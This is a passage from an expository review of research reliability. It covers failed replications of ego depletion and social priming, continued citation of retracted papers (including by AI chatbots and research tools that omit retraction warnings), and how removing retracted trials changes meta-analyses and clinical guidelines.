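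Other corrections gave different estimates. "Trim and fill", which adds imaginary studies until the pattern is symmetrical, added 73 and lowered the average only to about 0.5. A variant of PET gave 0.25. Carter and McCullough preferred PET because simulations had shown that it was more accurate than the variant when the true effect is zero, though it also tends to underestimate real effects. They also cited a simulation of a literature on a nonexistent effect, in which selective publication alone produced an average d of 0.35 and adding flexible analysis raised it to 0.48.

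The figure of 50,445 missing experiments is much less reassuring than it sounds, because it assumes that those experiments average exactly zero. If the true effect is zero and journals publish the experiments that came out positive by luck, the unpublished ones will average slightly below zero, so far fewer are needed to cancel the published ones. If one attempt in ten produces a false confirmation, about 1,500 attempts would be enough to yield 151 significant results with no real effect.

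In 2015 Carter and colleagues published another meta-analysis, which used stricter rules and included unpublished experiments. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, they found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardised test. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* objected that they had discarded most of the relevant published work and relied on unpublished studies from a small group of investigators, and that their average before correction was still 0.43. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014), in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as "Too Incredible"*, had replied more mildly to the earlier analysis. These objections had some force, since a statistical correction can only estimate what nobody reported, and settling the dispute required new experiments.

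### Tests across many laboratories

In a *preregistered* experiment, researchers publicly commit to their predictions, methods and analysis before they see the results, which leaves much less room for flexible analysis. If many laboratories run the same experiment and agree to publish every result, they also eliminate publication bias.

Hagger organised the first such test of ego depletion, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). It used a computer task from a 2014 study in which participants had to hold back an automatic response. In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), Dang, Barker and colleagues repeated an experiment that had recently found a medium-sized effect. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues asked experts on the theory to propose suitable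 tasks, and the participating laboratories then rated how well each would work.

| Test | Laboratories | Participants | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |
| Dang, Barker and colleagues | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 (statistically significant) |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |

Weighted by the number of people analysed, the three effects average about 0.06, a tenth of the 2010 estimate. Vohs and colleagues also found that their data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if it was somewhere around 0.30. They had excluded 30% of participants under rules fixed in advance, far more than they had expected. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but that analysis was exploratory.

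There may well be a real effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, but it would do little to vindicate the earlier literature. An experiment with 54 people would have only about a 5% chance of producing a significant result in the predicted direction, compared with 2.5% if there were no effect. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 3,000 participants. The older experiments were so small that their positive results would have been almost entirely luck.

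Some of the refinements failed along with the basic effect. Vohs and colleagues found no sign that depletion depended on people's beliefs about willpower, their general self-control or their tendency to act promptly. Participants in the depletion group were no less motivated than the others, contrary to the theory that depletion works by reducing motivation.

### The defenders' replies

After the 2016 test, Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that few earlier studies had used its computer task. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* agreed but doubted that the two would have questioned the task if the results had been positive. According to Hagger, Baumeister's group had supported the protocol beforehand. Vohs co-led the 2021 test, which used tasks common in earlier depletion studies and produced nearly the same result. The choice of task therefore does not seem to explain the 2016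 failure.

Another reply is that the manipulations were too weak to deplete anyone, but in the 2021 test the more effortful manipulation did not lead to greater depletion. In one version, some participants had to write a story without using the letters A or N. They rated the task as far more effortful than the control group rated theirs (d = 3.09) but did no worse on the next task (d = 0.01). The other version, which involved crossing out letters, had a smaller effect on rated effort (d = 0.46) and a larger one on later performance (d = 0.12), though neither version's effect on performance was significant.

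However, effortful tasks are not always tiring, and these increased reported fatigue only slightly (d = 0.24). The depletion effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue, which fits the theory, but participants rated their fatigue after both tasks, so those who struggled with the second may have remembered the first as more tiring. Longer and more exhausting tasks might still impair self-control, and it would be surprising if nothing did. But most of the experiments that made the theory famous also used tasks lasting only minutes. If such tasks are too weak to produce the effect in thousands of people, they are unlikely to have produced it in groups of 54, so anyone who defends the theory this way has to give up most of the evidence for it.

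The theory has also changed. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) proposed that people begin to conserve energy well before they run out, but can still use it when a task matters enough or when they expect to recover soon. This is plausible and closer to how physical tiredness works, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a participant who shows no depletion may have been motivated enough to overcome it. For a test to be useful, researchers would have to specify in advance when people will hold back.

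Some later experiments have supported the effect. One was the test by Dang, Barker and colleagues, whose estimate rose to 0.16 after they excluded people who may have responded at random. Garrison, Finley and Schmeichel (2019) also reported reduced control of attention in two large preregistered experiments. In a 2024 review, *Self-control and limited willpower*, Baumeister and colleagues called the effect's replicability well established and recommended longer, stronger manipulations. The preregistered successes deserve more weight than the older literature, but "well established" is too strong when the average estimate from the three largest coordinated tests is 0.06.

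### Slow walkers and social priming

The best-known social priming experiment comes from a 1996 paper by John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows. Students made sentences out of scrambled words. For half of them, the words included some associated with old people, such as "Florida", "wrinkle" and "bingo". As each student left, an assistant secretly timed how long they took to walk just under ten metres down a corridor. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.3 seconds on average, compared with 7.3 for the others. A second run gave almost the same result, but each run had only 30 participants.

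Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with 120 participants and timed the walk with infrared sensors. The words made no difference to walking speed. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. Participants who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. Experimenters may therefore have passed on their expectations without realising it, although Bargh maintained that those in the 1996 study had not known which words each student saw.

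By then social priming had reached a wide public. In the 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had told readers that disbelief in such results was "not an option". In September 2012 he wrote an open letter to priming researchers, warning of a "train wreck looming" and urging them to set up a chain of laboratories that would replicate one another's work. In 2017, replying to a critique on the blog Replication Index, he conceded that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". Such studies are too small to reliably detect the effects they look for, so some should fail even if the effects are real. Kahneman accepted that the absence of failures from the literature should have been a warning.

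The Many Labs project tested 13 psychological findings at 36 sites, and those that failed to replicate included two other priming effects. In one original study, reminders of money had made people more supportive of the existing social system in the United States, with a d of 0.80 from 30 participants. In the other, a glimpse of the American flag had shifted people's political views to the right, with a d of 0.50 from 70 participants. Hardwicke and colleagues report a new estimate of 0.01 for both effects, from 6,333 and 4,896 participants respectively.

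Defenders argue that primes work differently in different places and populations, so a failure elsewhere proves little. Dai and colleagues offered support in a 2023 meta-analysis of 351 studies, which found an average d of 0.37 and concluded that publication bias had inflated it only slightly. But *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (2022), by Mac Giolla and colleagues, covered 70 attempts to repeat priming experiments closely. Of the 18 attempts that involved at least one of the original authors, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams did, and their average effect was almost exactly zero.

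The original researchers may have skills that others lack, but an effect that nobody else can produce is of little use for later research to build on. The independent replications are also better evidence than the meta-analysis, because any correction for bias has to use the results researchers chose to report to infer the ones they left out. None of this casts doubt on simpler forms of priming. For example, reading "doctor" reliably helps people recognise "nurse" a moment later.

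These were bad cases of a wider problem in psychology. *Good science is reproducible science*, from Science in the Classroom, describes a project, published in 2015, in which psychologists repeated about 100 studies from three leading journals, using protocols they had shown to the original authors. Of the 97 original studies with significant results, 36% produced a significant result again, according to the encyclopedia article *Replication crisis*. The rate was 50% in cognitive psychology and 25% in social psychology.

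### Citations after a failed replication

The 2016 test had almost no visible effect on how often researchers cited the radish paper. Hardwicke and colleagues counted 191 citations in 2015 and 199 in 2019. In a sample of the citing papers, they classed 79% of citations from before the test as favourable, and 77% of those from after it. Only about a fifth of the later papers mentioned the test at all. Of the 24 that cited both and still took a favourable view of the original, 13 included an argument for doing so. Across all the findings the team studied, the usual argument was that the replication had used different methods or conditions.

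Studies of larger groups of papers point to a modest decline in citations after a failed replication. von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles from the 2015 project. A failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, a difference that could have been due to chance. Less than 3% of the papers citing the originals also cited the replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* used 95 replications from the same project and also found little change. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied a larger set of failures, comparing 228 papers with their own earlier citation trends. They estimated a 14% drop, from about 24 citations a year to 21, and found that the drop grew over time.

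These estimates are closer than they appear, since the smaller studies could easily have missed a 14% drop. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that even this drop may partly reflect other criticism of the same papers. Citations can also fall for reasons unrelated to trust. Replication Index's *Citation Counts in Psychological Science After the Bubble Burst* (2024) attributes the end of the rise in citation counts in 2021 mainly to the Web of Science database, which probably dropped many low-quality journals.

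Findings that fail to replicate may also attract more attention from the start. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from psychology, economics and general science journals. Those that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than the others, and the gap persisted after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure. Experts betting on the outcomes had predicted fairly well which studies would replicate, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though they could not test this explanation with their data. If the pattern holds more widely, more later research will build on unreliable findings than on reliable ones, even before anyone can check them.

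### Where the two literatures stand

Doubts about both effects took a long time to reach the wider field. The detection delay was 16 years for the walking experiment. For ego depletion, it was about 16 years if measured to the 2014 analysis and 18 if measured to the 2016 test. Researchers who privately failed to replicate the effects could have shortened both delays if they had been able to publish their results and had expected others to take them seriously.

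Social priming has lost much of its standing. In *Does Science Self-Correct?*, Clancy cites reporting in *Nature* that research using it has declined rapidly, but found no formal study of the decline. The change was not immediate. Replication Index's *Psychological Science is Self-Correcting* (2019) found that citations of Bargh's work were still rising after Kahneman's letter. Researchers who still study priming now have to explain why independent teams so rarely find its effects on behaviour.

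Ego depletion has kept more support than social priming, partly because mental tiredness is a familiar experience. Its defenders have moved towards longer tasks and a theory about conserving energy. That work may establish that prolonged effort weakens self-control, but it would need new evidence, because the hundreds of short experiments cannot show this. Hagger, who once blamed a laboratory's failure to find the effect on its own technique, now describes the published literature as biased and says the replications changed his mind.

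## Retracted papers that go on being cited

Researchers go on citing many retracted papers for years, and they rarely mention the retraction. Retraction does usually reduce citations, and by more than failed replications did in psychology. It should also be easier to interpret, because the journal or the authors formally withdraw the paper, whereas a failed replication leaves the paper in place and readers can reasonably disagree about what the failure means.

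### Citations after retraction

For *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) took the 7,813 papers that PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, listed as retracted in August 2020, and searched about two million open-access articles for passages citing them. They found 13,252 passages published after the calendar year of the retraction, a cutoff chosen so that most authors would have had time to learn of it. They searched each passage and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", checked whether the article also cited the retraction notice, and read every match. Only 722 passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

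Retraction also made little difference to where in an article the citations appeared. About 7% of citing passages from before the retraction were in methods sections, compared with 5% of later ones. In both periods, most of the others were in introductions and discussions.

Authors are more likely to acknowledge a well-publicized retraction. Hsiao and Schneider cite a study of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* fully retracted in 2010. About 72% of later citations mentioned the retraction. The figure for two prominent Covid-19 papers was 47.5%.

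*Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences* (Cabanac and Weber-Boer) reports the largest recent count, covering 12.2 million articles published between 2005 and 2024. The number of articles citing a paper that had already been retracted rose from 674 in 2005 (0.18% of articles) to 13,927 in 2024 (1.4%). Longer reference lists explain only part of the increase, since the share of references that cite retracted papers also rose almost sixfold, to about one in 2,200. Authors may be no more careless than before, because there are now many more retracted papers to cite. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) reports that journals retracted 13,210 papers in 2023, more than in any earlier year.

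A typical retracted paper receives few citations a year or more after its retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, randomly sampled 400 retracted papers and found citation records for 397. Other works had cited 212 of them (53%) at least a year after the retraction. The median paper received one such citation, and a single paper received 637 of the total 2,210.

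To estimate how retraction affects citations, Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 in the year after that. Retraction therefore seems to have halved the citations the papers would otherwise have received in the first year and cut them by nearly two-thirds in the second.

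Citations fall more after retraction when a paper is well known. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, matched 5,256 retracted papers with others that had received the same number of citations before the retraction. Highly cited papers lost more citations, and usually a larger share of them, although some of the differences in share could have been due to chance. Memon and colleagues suggest that people pass on news of a retraction mainly to those who already know the finding, so the news spreads further when the finding is widely known.

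### Presence and reliance

These counts show where retracted papers appear, but not whether the citing work relies on them. Of the 722 passages that acknowledged a retraction, 453 cited the paper as related work. Others presented it as an example of bad science or explained why a review had left it out. One article on a lung cancer drug cited a retracted study, acknowledged the retraction, and pointed to later evidence for the same finding. The 12,530 passages that did not mention the retraction are harder to interpret, since many may cite the paper only as background.

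Gracia had an AI model read 32 citations to see how the citing papers used the retracted work, but could confirm only 24, mainly because publishers' websites blocked the model. In those 24 cases, 15 papers relied on the retracted results and none mentioned the retraction. Gracia presents them only as individual cases because the check fell short of the standard set in advance.

A retracted finding can be true. In Gracia's data on about 12,700 retracted papers, the reasons given in the notices included errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11%, duplicate publication for 10%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. A plagiarised result may be sound, in which case someone who relies on it has mainly credited the wrong author.

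Citation counts can also miss reliance on a retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. It identified 35 papers that described the retracted paper's methods or results, and 161 papers that cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 used information from the retracted paper without citing it. The number of such papers does not show whether their conclusions hold.

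### The Asemi clinical trials

One set of papers made it possible to compare different kinds of warning. In 2019 Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland reported 172 papers on clinical trials by the Iranian nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi to the journals that published them. They alleged unethical conduct, irregular data and results that did not match the study designs. In 2026 they posted an analysis of what happened to the papers' citations, which the news site Retraction Watch described in *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*.

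Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, attached expressions of concern to 38 and published some other notice for 41. The other 70 had no notice and served as the comparison group. Citations of papers with and without notices both peaked between 45 and 65 months after publication and then declined. The researchers found "little evidence" that any type of notice had a meaningful effect.

The comparison group matters because journals published the notices an average of about five years after the papers, close to when citations peaked anyway. Anyone who looked only at the papers with notices would have seen citations fall afterwards and might have credited the notices.

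The result seems to contradict the large drop that Mohasel Arjomandi found. One possible reason is that only 23 of the Asemi papers were retracted, so the analysis could have missed a real effect. Most of the other notices were milder and harder to find. The comparison papers were also by Asemi and faced the same allegations, so readers wary of his work may have avoided both groups. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the study of biomedical citations, told Retraction Watch that she was not convinced the result would generalise. The four researchers think it does, because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. But a single author's papers can share unusual features wherever they appear, and the larger study is better evidence about retractions in general. The Asemi analysis is more informative about late notices and warnings that stop short of retraction.

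### Late manuscripts, saved copies and obscure notices

Some authors cite a retracted paper because they finished their manuscript before the notice appeared. Hsiao and Schneider cite a median delay of 224 days between submission and publication at medical journals, and a maximum of 1,034. If a journal retracts a paper in November, an article that cites it and was submitted in October may well appear the following spring and count as a post-retraction citation. This delay probably accounts for some of the citations in the first year after retraction, but for far fewer of the later ones.

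Authors may also work from a copy they saved years earlier, which does not change when the journal adds a warning to its website. Many copies in online repositories do not change either. Sharma and Khurana (2025), in *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications*, report a finding from anaesthesiology and intensive care medicine that 89% of authors who had cited retracted articles did not know about the retractions. The suggested causes were saved copies and inadequate notification by journals. Ignorance cannot explain every case, since Sharma and Khurana also cite an estimate that about 18% of authors cite their own work after it is retracted.

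Even an author who looks the paper up again may not see a warning. Hsiao and Schneider describe a check of 150 retracted papers in which publishers had labelled the PDFs of 132. PubMed marked all 150 as retracted, but CINAHL, a database of nursing and health research, marked none. According to a comment that the researchers posted below the Retraction Watch article, some notices on the Asemi trials appeared only on the journals' web pages and never reached the indexing services. Another commenter downloaded the records of 47 retracted papers in bulk from the Web of Science database. The only sign of retraction was in the article-type field, and the commenter's reference software did not raise its usual alert.

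### Reference lists copied unread

An author who copies a reference from another paper's list may never open the cited paper or its web page, and so may miss even a prominent retraction notice. Researchers can estimate how common this copying is by looking at misprints in references. A physics reference typically contains about ten digits, which give the journal volume, page number and year. Two authors who each take these details from the original paper are unlikely to get the same digit wrong in the same way, so when many papers contain an identical misprint, most of their authors probably copied it.

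*Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) applied this reasoning to twelve famous physics papers. One of them, a 1973 paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, had 4,301 citations, of which 196 contained misprints. Only 45 of these misprints were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. At least 151 of the 196 faulty references therefore seem to be copies.

Most references contain no misprint, so Simkin and Roychowdhury needed a further assumption to say anything about them. They assumed that authors are as likely to copy a faulty reference as a correct one, since someone who doesn't check it cannot tell the difference. Each distinct misprint in the example had produced 151/45 ≈ 3.4 copies on average. If correct references spread at the same rate, there are about 3.4 copied references for every one that an author took from the original. The share taken from the original is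 then

1 / (1 + 3.4) ≈ 0.23.

This is the same as dividing the 45 distinct misprints by the total of 196. Correcting for new misprints made while copying lowers the answer slightly, to 0.22. For the twelve papers, this method gives shares between 11% and 58%. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that authors copy about 70% to 90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

The figure is less certain as an estimate of how many authors have not read what they cite. Someone may read a paper and then copy its details from another paper's reference list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but think it simpler to assume that people who copy a reference have not read the paper. The data also date from 2002 and 2003 and cover only celebrated papers, which authors may feel they know without reading. Many researchers now download references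 from databases, so an identical misprint could come from a faulty database record. The evidence for widespread copying is strong, but the estimate of 70% to 90% may not apply to biomedical papers today.

Researchers can keep citing a retracted paper because they copy references to it, without anyone deciding that it is still reliable. If a review cited the paper before the retraction, later authors can copy the reference from the review, and others can copy it from them.

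### Wikipedia and patents

Unlike a published paper, a Wikipedia article can be corrected at any time, but editors are often slow to deal with retractions. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English-language site. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction, 20.1% afterwards without warning readers, and the rest afterwards with a note that the paper was retracted.

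The Wikipedia citations that needed correction went uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only when an editor removed it or added a warning to the article's main text. They did not count the labels that a program called RetractionBot adds to retracted papers in reference lists, because many readers never see them. Counting those labels would presumably shorten the measured delay. Editors corrected citations sooner when the bot had flagged them.

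Encyclopedia editors were slower to correct citations of retracted papers that had more academic citations, perhaps because such papers seem authoritative. Memon and colleagues found that researchers, by contrast, respond more strongly when a highly cited paper is retracted. News of a retraction that spreads among specialists may not reach encyclopedia editors.

Patents are harder to correct. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* describes an analysis by Hana Kim of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, who found 401 US patents that cite retracted papers, about 0.3% of the 136,162 patents in the analysis that cite any scientific paper. In 195 cases the retraction came before the patent application, in 92 during its examination, and in 114 after the patent was granted.

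Several readers of the article, including an inventor with more than a hundred patents, objected that citing a paper in a patent does not imply that its results are right. Applicants must disclose earlier work that bears on their invention, and a retracted paper can still show that an idea was already public. This is a good objection to the total of 401, but Kim also examined 39 of the patents more closely and judged that 19 relied substantially on the retracted work. Because Kim chose the 39 partly for their influence, the proportion may differ among the rest.

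The United States has no procedure for retracting a patent. A judge can invalidate one, but the text remains available. The patent office can attach a certificate of correction, but this does not change the text and is easy to miss, according to Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University.

### Chatbot answers

Language models learn from large collections of text that often include retracted papers without the retraction notices. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used for training, contains about 12,200 papers that were retracted before December 2022. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

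Tests have found that AI systems often use retracted papers without warning users. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell articles. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted article in 74 cases, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek may have recognised the retractions or simply drawn on other material. In another test, cited in *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a smaller ChatGPT model wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that were retracted or otherwise doubtful. None mentioned the problem.

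Tools designed for researchers have not reliably done better. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that in June 2025 journalists asked four such tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to five, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only five.

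Asking a chatbot whether a paper is retracted has not been a dependable check either. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, 50 of them retracted papers by the anaesthesiologist Joachim Boldt. According to Retraction Watch, the chatbots could not reliably pick out the retracted papers and gave different answers to the same prompt. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* compared nine free tools, and the best, ChatGPT 5, handled eight of 15 retracted articles correctly. Newer models may do better, especially if they can search a current retraction database.

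An experiment with corrected EU laws suggests that missing labels are a large part of the problem. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each version was dated and the correction was labelled, the four larger models chose the corrected wording at least 99% of the time.

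## How much damage a flawed paper does to the work that cites it

The damage is easiest to measure in a meta-analysis, because its conclusion is an average of earlier results and anyone with the data can remove the flawed one and recalculate. When researchers did this for retracted clinical trials, about four in five meta-analyses kept both the direction and the statistical significance of their result. The damage is much harder to measure in other kinds of research, and people disagree about whether false findings usually make much difference to later work.

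### Taking a trial out of the average

Meta-analyses give more weight to more precise trials. In the simplest method, a trial's weight *w* is 1/SE², where SE is its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result. Doubling the number of patients roughly doubles the weight. If the trials' results are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the pooled estimate is

(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

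Suppose three sound trials find that a drug reduces pain by 0, 1 and 2 points, each with a standard error of 1 and therefore a weight of 1. A fabricated fourth trial reports a reduction of 4 points in twice as many patients, so its weight is 2. The pooled estimate is

(0 + 1 + 2 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 2.2 points.

Without the fabricated trial, it falls to 1 point, and the confidence interval includes zero. If there had been 19 sound trials with the same average, removing the fabricated one would have made much less difference:

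| Sound trials | Estimate with the fabricated trial | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.1) | 1.0 (−0.1 to 2.1) |
| 19 | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.7) | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) |

### Meta-analyses without their retracted trials

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) made this calculation on a large scale in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. Their study, VITALITY, began with 1,330 retracted randomised trials. The team found 312 of these in meta-analyses from 847 systematic reviews, which aim to gather all the evidence on a question. The team exactly reproduced 3,902 of the reviews' meta-analyses, then reran them without the retracted trials.

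The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and its statistical significance in 16.0%. At least one of the two changed in 20.6%, and both changed in 3.9%. The effect size changed by more than half in 15.7%. These percentages are adjusted because many of the meta-analyses shared a trial or came from the same review.

VITALITY therefore gives a rare estimate of the share of dependent results that fail, though the estimate depends on what counts as failure. A result that goes from just significant to just short of significance has hardly changed, so 20.6% is probably too high. The clearest failures are the 5% of eligible meta-analyses that contained only retracted trials, since removing those trials left no evidence. Xu and colleagues seem to count these meta-analyses as changes in both direction and significance, so the rate of true reversals may be below 3.9%.

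As in the invented example, the results of small meta-analyses were more likely to change direction. The odds were 2.6 times as high with 10 trials as with 20 or more. Findings about a treatment's harms changed direction more often than findings about its benefits (11.6% compared with 8.0%), probably because harms are rarer and fewer trials report them.

The reason for the retraction made almost no difference. The direction of the effect changed in 8.5% of meta-analyses when the retracted trials had problems with their data, and in 8.0% when the retractions were for other reasons. Statistical significance changed in about 16% of each group. If false data were the main cause of the changes, the first group should have changed more often. Many small meta-analyses would probably also change if someone removed a sound trial. The figures therefore measure how much the conclusions depended on the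 retracted trials, but not how much false data had biased them.

A smaller study of 50 reviews in 25 leading general medical journals gave broadly similar results. CRESS, the French research institute whose methods team led the study, reports that the researchers reran 166 meta-analyses and that 96% of the new estimates stayed within the original confidence intervals. Statistical significance changed in 11%. However, the researchers judged that 14% of the reviews would have needed a clinically meaningful change to the findings in their abstracts. A review can contain many meta-analyses, so a few changed results can alter its message.

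Neither study covers flawed trials that journals have not retracted. *Beyond retractions*, a response to VITALITY, describes retractions as a small part of a much larger problem. The total damage from flawed trials is probably larger than these studies suggest, but nobody can rerun a meta-analysis without the flawed trials until someone identifies them.

### From reviews to guidelines

Doctors often follow clinical guidelines, which rely on systematic reviews. Xu and colleagues found 68 reviews with at least one meta-analysis that changed substantially, meaning that the direction of its effect changed and its result was statistically significant before the change, after it, or both. They then found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from those reviews.

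The 157 guidelines did not necessarily give bad advice, because a guideline may use a different part of the review. One review compared droperidol with granisetron for nausea after surgery. Its pooled result favoured granisetron, but 16 of the 19 trials were later retracted, and the remaining three showed no clear difference. A 2014 anaesthesia guideline cited the review but did not use that result. The review also compared droperidol with a placebo to see whether it caused dizziness, and all eight trials in that comparison were retracted. These retractions mattered more to the guideline, because it stated that "valid meta-analyses" had established the safety of such drugs. But that statement covered many drugs and side effects, so losing the evidence on droperidol and dizziness would not necessarily overturn it.

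The count of 157 also leaves out guidelines in other languages and guidelines that used a retracted trial directly rather than through a systematic review. Such reviews are seldom corrected. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

### Boldt's trials of hydroxyethyl starch

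Hydroxyethyl starch is a fluid that hospitals give through a drip to restore blood volume. In 2013 doctors were using it routinely without convincing evidence that it helped, according to the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination's *Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good*. Some of the research on it came from Joachim Boldt, an anaesthesiologist who had papers retracted. Medical Xpress (2013) quoted researchers as saying that all major reviews and guidelines were being revised to account for the retractions.

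Ryan Zarychanski and colleagues published a new meta-analysis that year, covering 38 trials in critically ill patients. Seven were by Boldt. Journals had not retracted these because they appeared before 1999, the cutoff date for the misconduct investigation, as MDedge reported. The team therefore calculated the risk of death with and without them. 2 Minute Medicine gives the results as risk ratios, where a number above 1 means more deaths among patients who received starch:

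| Trials included | Risk ratio for death |
|---|---|
| All | 1.07 (1.00 to 1.14) |
| All except Boldt's seven | 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17) |
| Boldt's seven only | 0.91 (0.74 to 1.12) |

Judging by the confidence intervals, Boldt's trials had about a tenth of the total weight. Including them turned fairly clear evidence of harm into a borderline result, but did not make starch look safe. His trials may have had more influence on earlier decisions, when there were fewer others. The editors of the journal *Open Medicine* had already told readers to treat an earlier review by Zarychanski's team, *Renal outcomes and mortality following hydroxyethyl starch resuscitation of critically ill patients*, with "extreme caution" because seven of its trials were Boldt's.

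It is harder to tell whether patients died because of Boldt's misconduct, since that depends on how many doctors would have stopped using starch sooner without his papers, which a meta-analysis cannot show. His papers were also not the only reason to doubt that starch was dangerous. A discussion below Retraction Watch's *Does scientific misconduct cause patient harm?* (2013) notes that a then-recent review by Cochrane, a respected publisher of medical reviews, had found no significant increase in deaths, even though one of its aims was to check the influence of Boldt's retracted work.

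### Following every citation from one paper

Outside meta-analysis, researchers usually have to read later papers to see how those papers used a flawed result. In *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, van der Vet and Nijveen (2016) did this for a December 2012 *Nature* paper reporting that a form of cell death requires the protein SIRT2. Its authors retracted it in February 2014 after several groups could not reproduce the finding.

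The researchers collected every paper that cited the *Nature* paper, every paper that cited those, and so on until the chains ended. By March 2015 the network contained 1,626 papers, up from 187 a year earlier. Only 57 cited the *Nature* paper directly. Nearly all of these repeated its finding without mentioning the retraction. About half were reviews, and all but one of the reviews presented the finding as fact. The original studies mostly cited the paper in their introductions or discussions, so although the claim spread widely, few of these studies seem to have depended on it.

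To see whether the finding had spread further, van der Vet and Nijveen searched the rest of the network for papers that mentioned both necrosis, the type of cell death involved, and sirtuins, the protein family that includes SIRT2. They read all ten papers they found, and the retracted finding had not reached any of them through another paper.

This is some evidence against long chains of error, but the test could easily have missed them. A paper might rely on the finding without using either search term, and the network covered little more than two years of research. The study also suggests that people cited the original directly because it was in a famous journal, whereas a claim from an obscure paper might lose its link to its source. The case study Hsiao and Schneider describe did find papers two steps away that used a retracted paper's information without citing it.

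Two later papers by unrelated researchers suggested that the retracted claim about SIRT2 might be correct.

### Citation losses as a measure of harm

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research*, reached a much more alarming conclusion using a far larger network. They wrote that retracted papers do more harm to papers that cite them indirectly than to those that cite them directly, and that the harm grows with distance. Their definition of harm is

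1 − (citations a paper received / average citations of comparable papers).

Comparable papers are those from the same journal and field, published within a year of each other. If comparable papers average 10 citations, the harm to a paper with 6 citations is 40%, and the harm to a paper with 15 is −50%.

Median harm to papers that directly cited a retracted paper rose from 11% in the second year after publication to 40% in the tenth. In the fourth year, it was 19% for papers that cited directly, 27% for those two citation steps away and 47% for those six steps away. Results varied widely, and in the second year a quarter of the directly citing papers received at least 69% more citations than average.

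This formula does not measure error, because its result does not depend on whether a paper's conclusions are right or whether the paper relied on the retracted work. Heibi and Peroni (2020), in *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles*, found that medical papers citing Wakefield's study of vaccines and autism often condemned it strongly. A paper that does so is one step from a retraction, so the formula can count it as harmed, even though rejecting a false result does not make its own conclusions unsound.

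The median harm can be positive even when retractions don't reduce citations, because a few papers in most journals receive far more citations than the rest, which pulls the average above the median. For example, if five papers receive 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 citations, the average is 4. The middle paper has 2, so the formula gives it 50% harm even if none of the five has any connection to a retraction.

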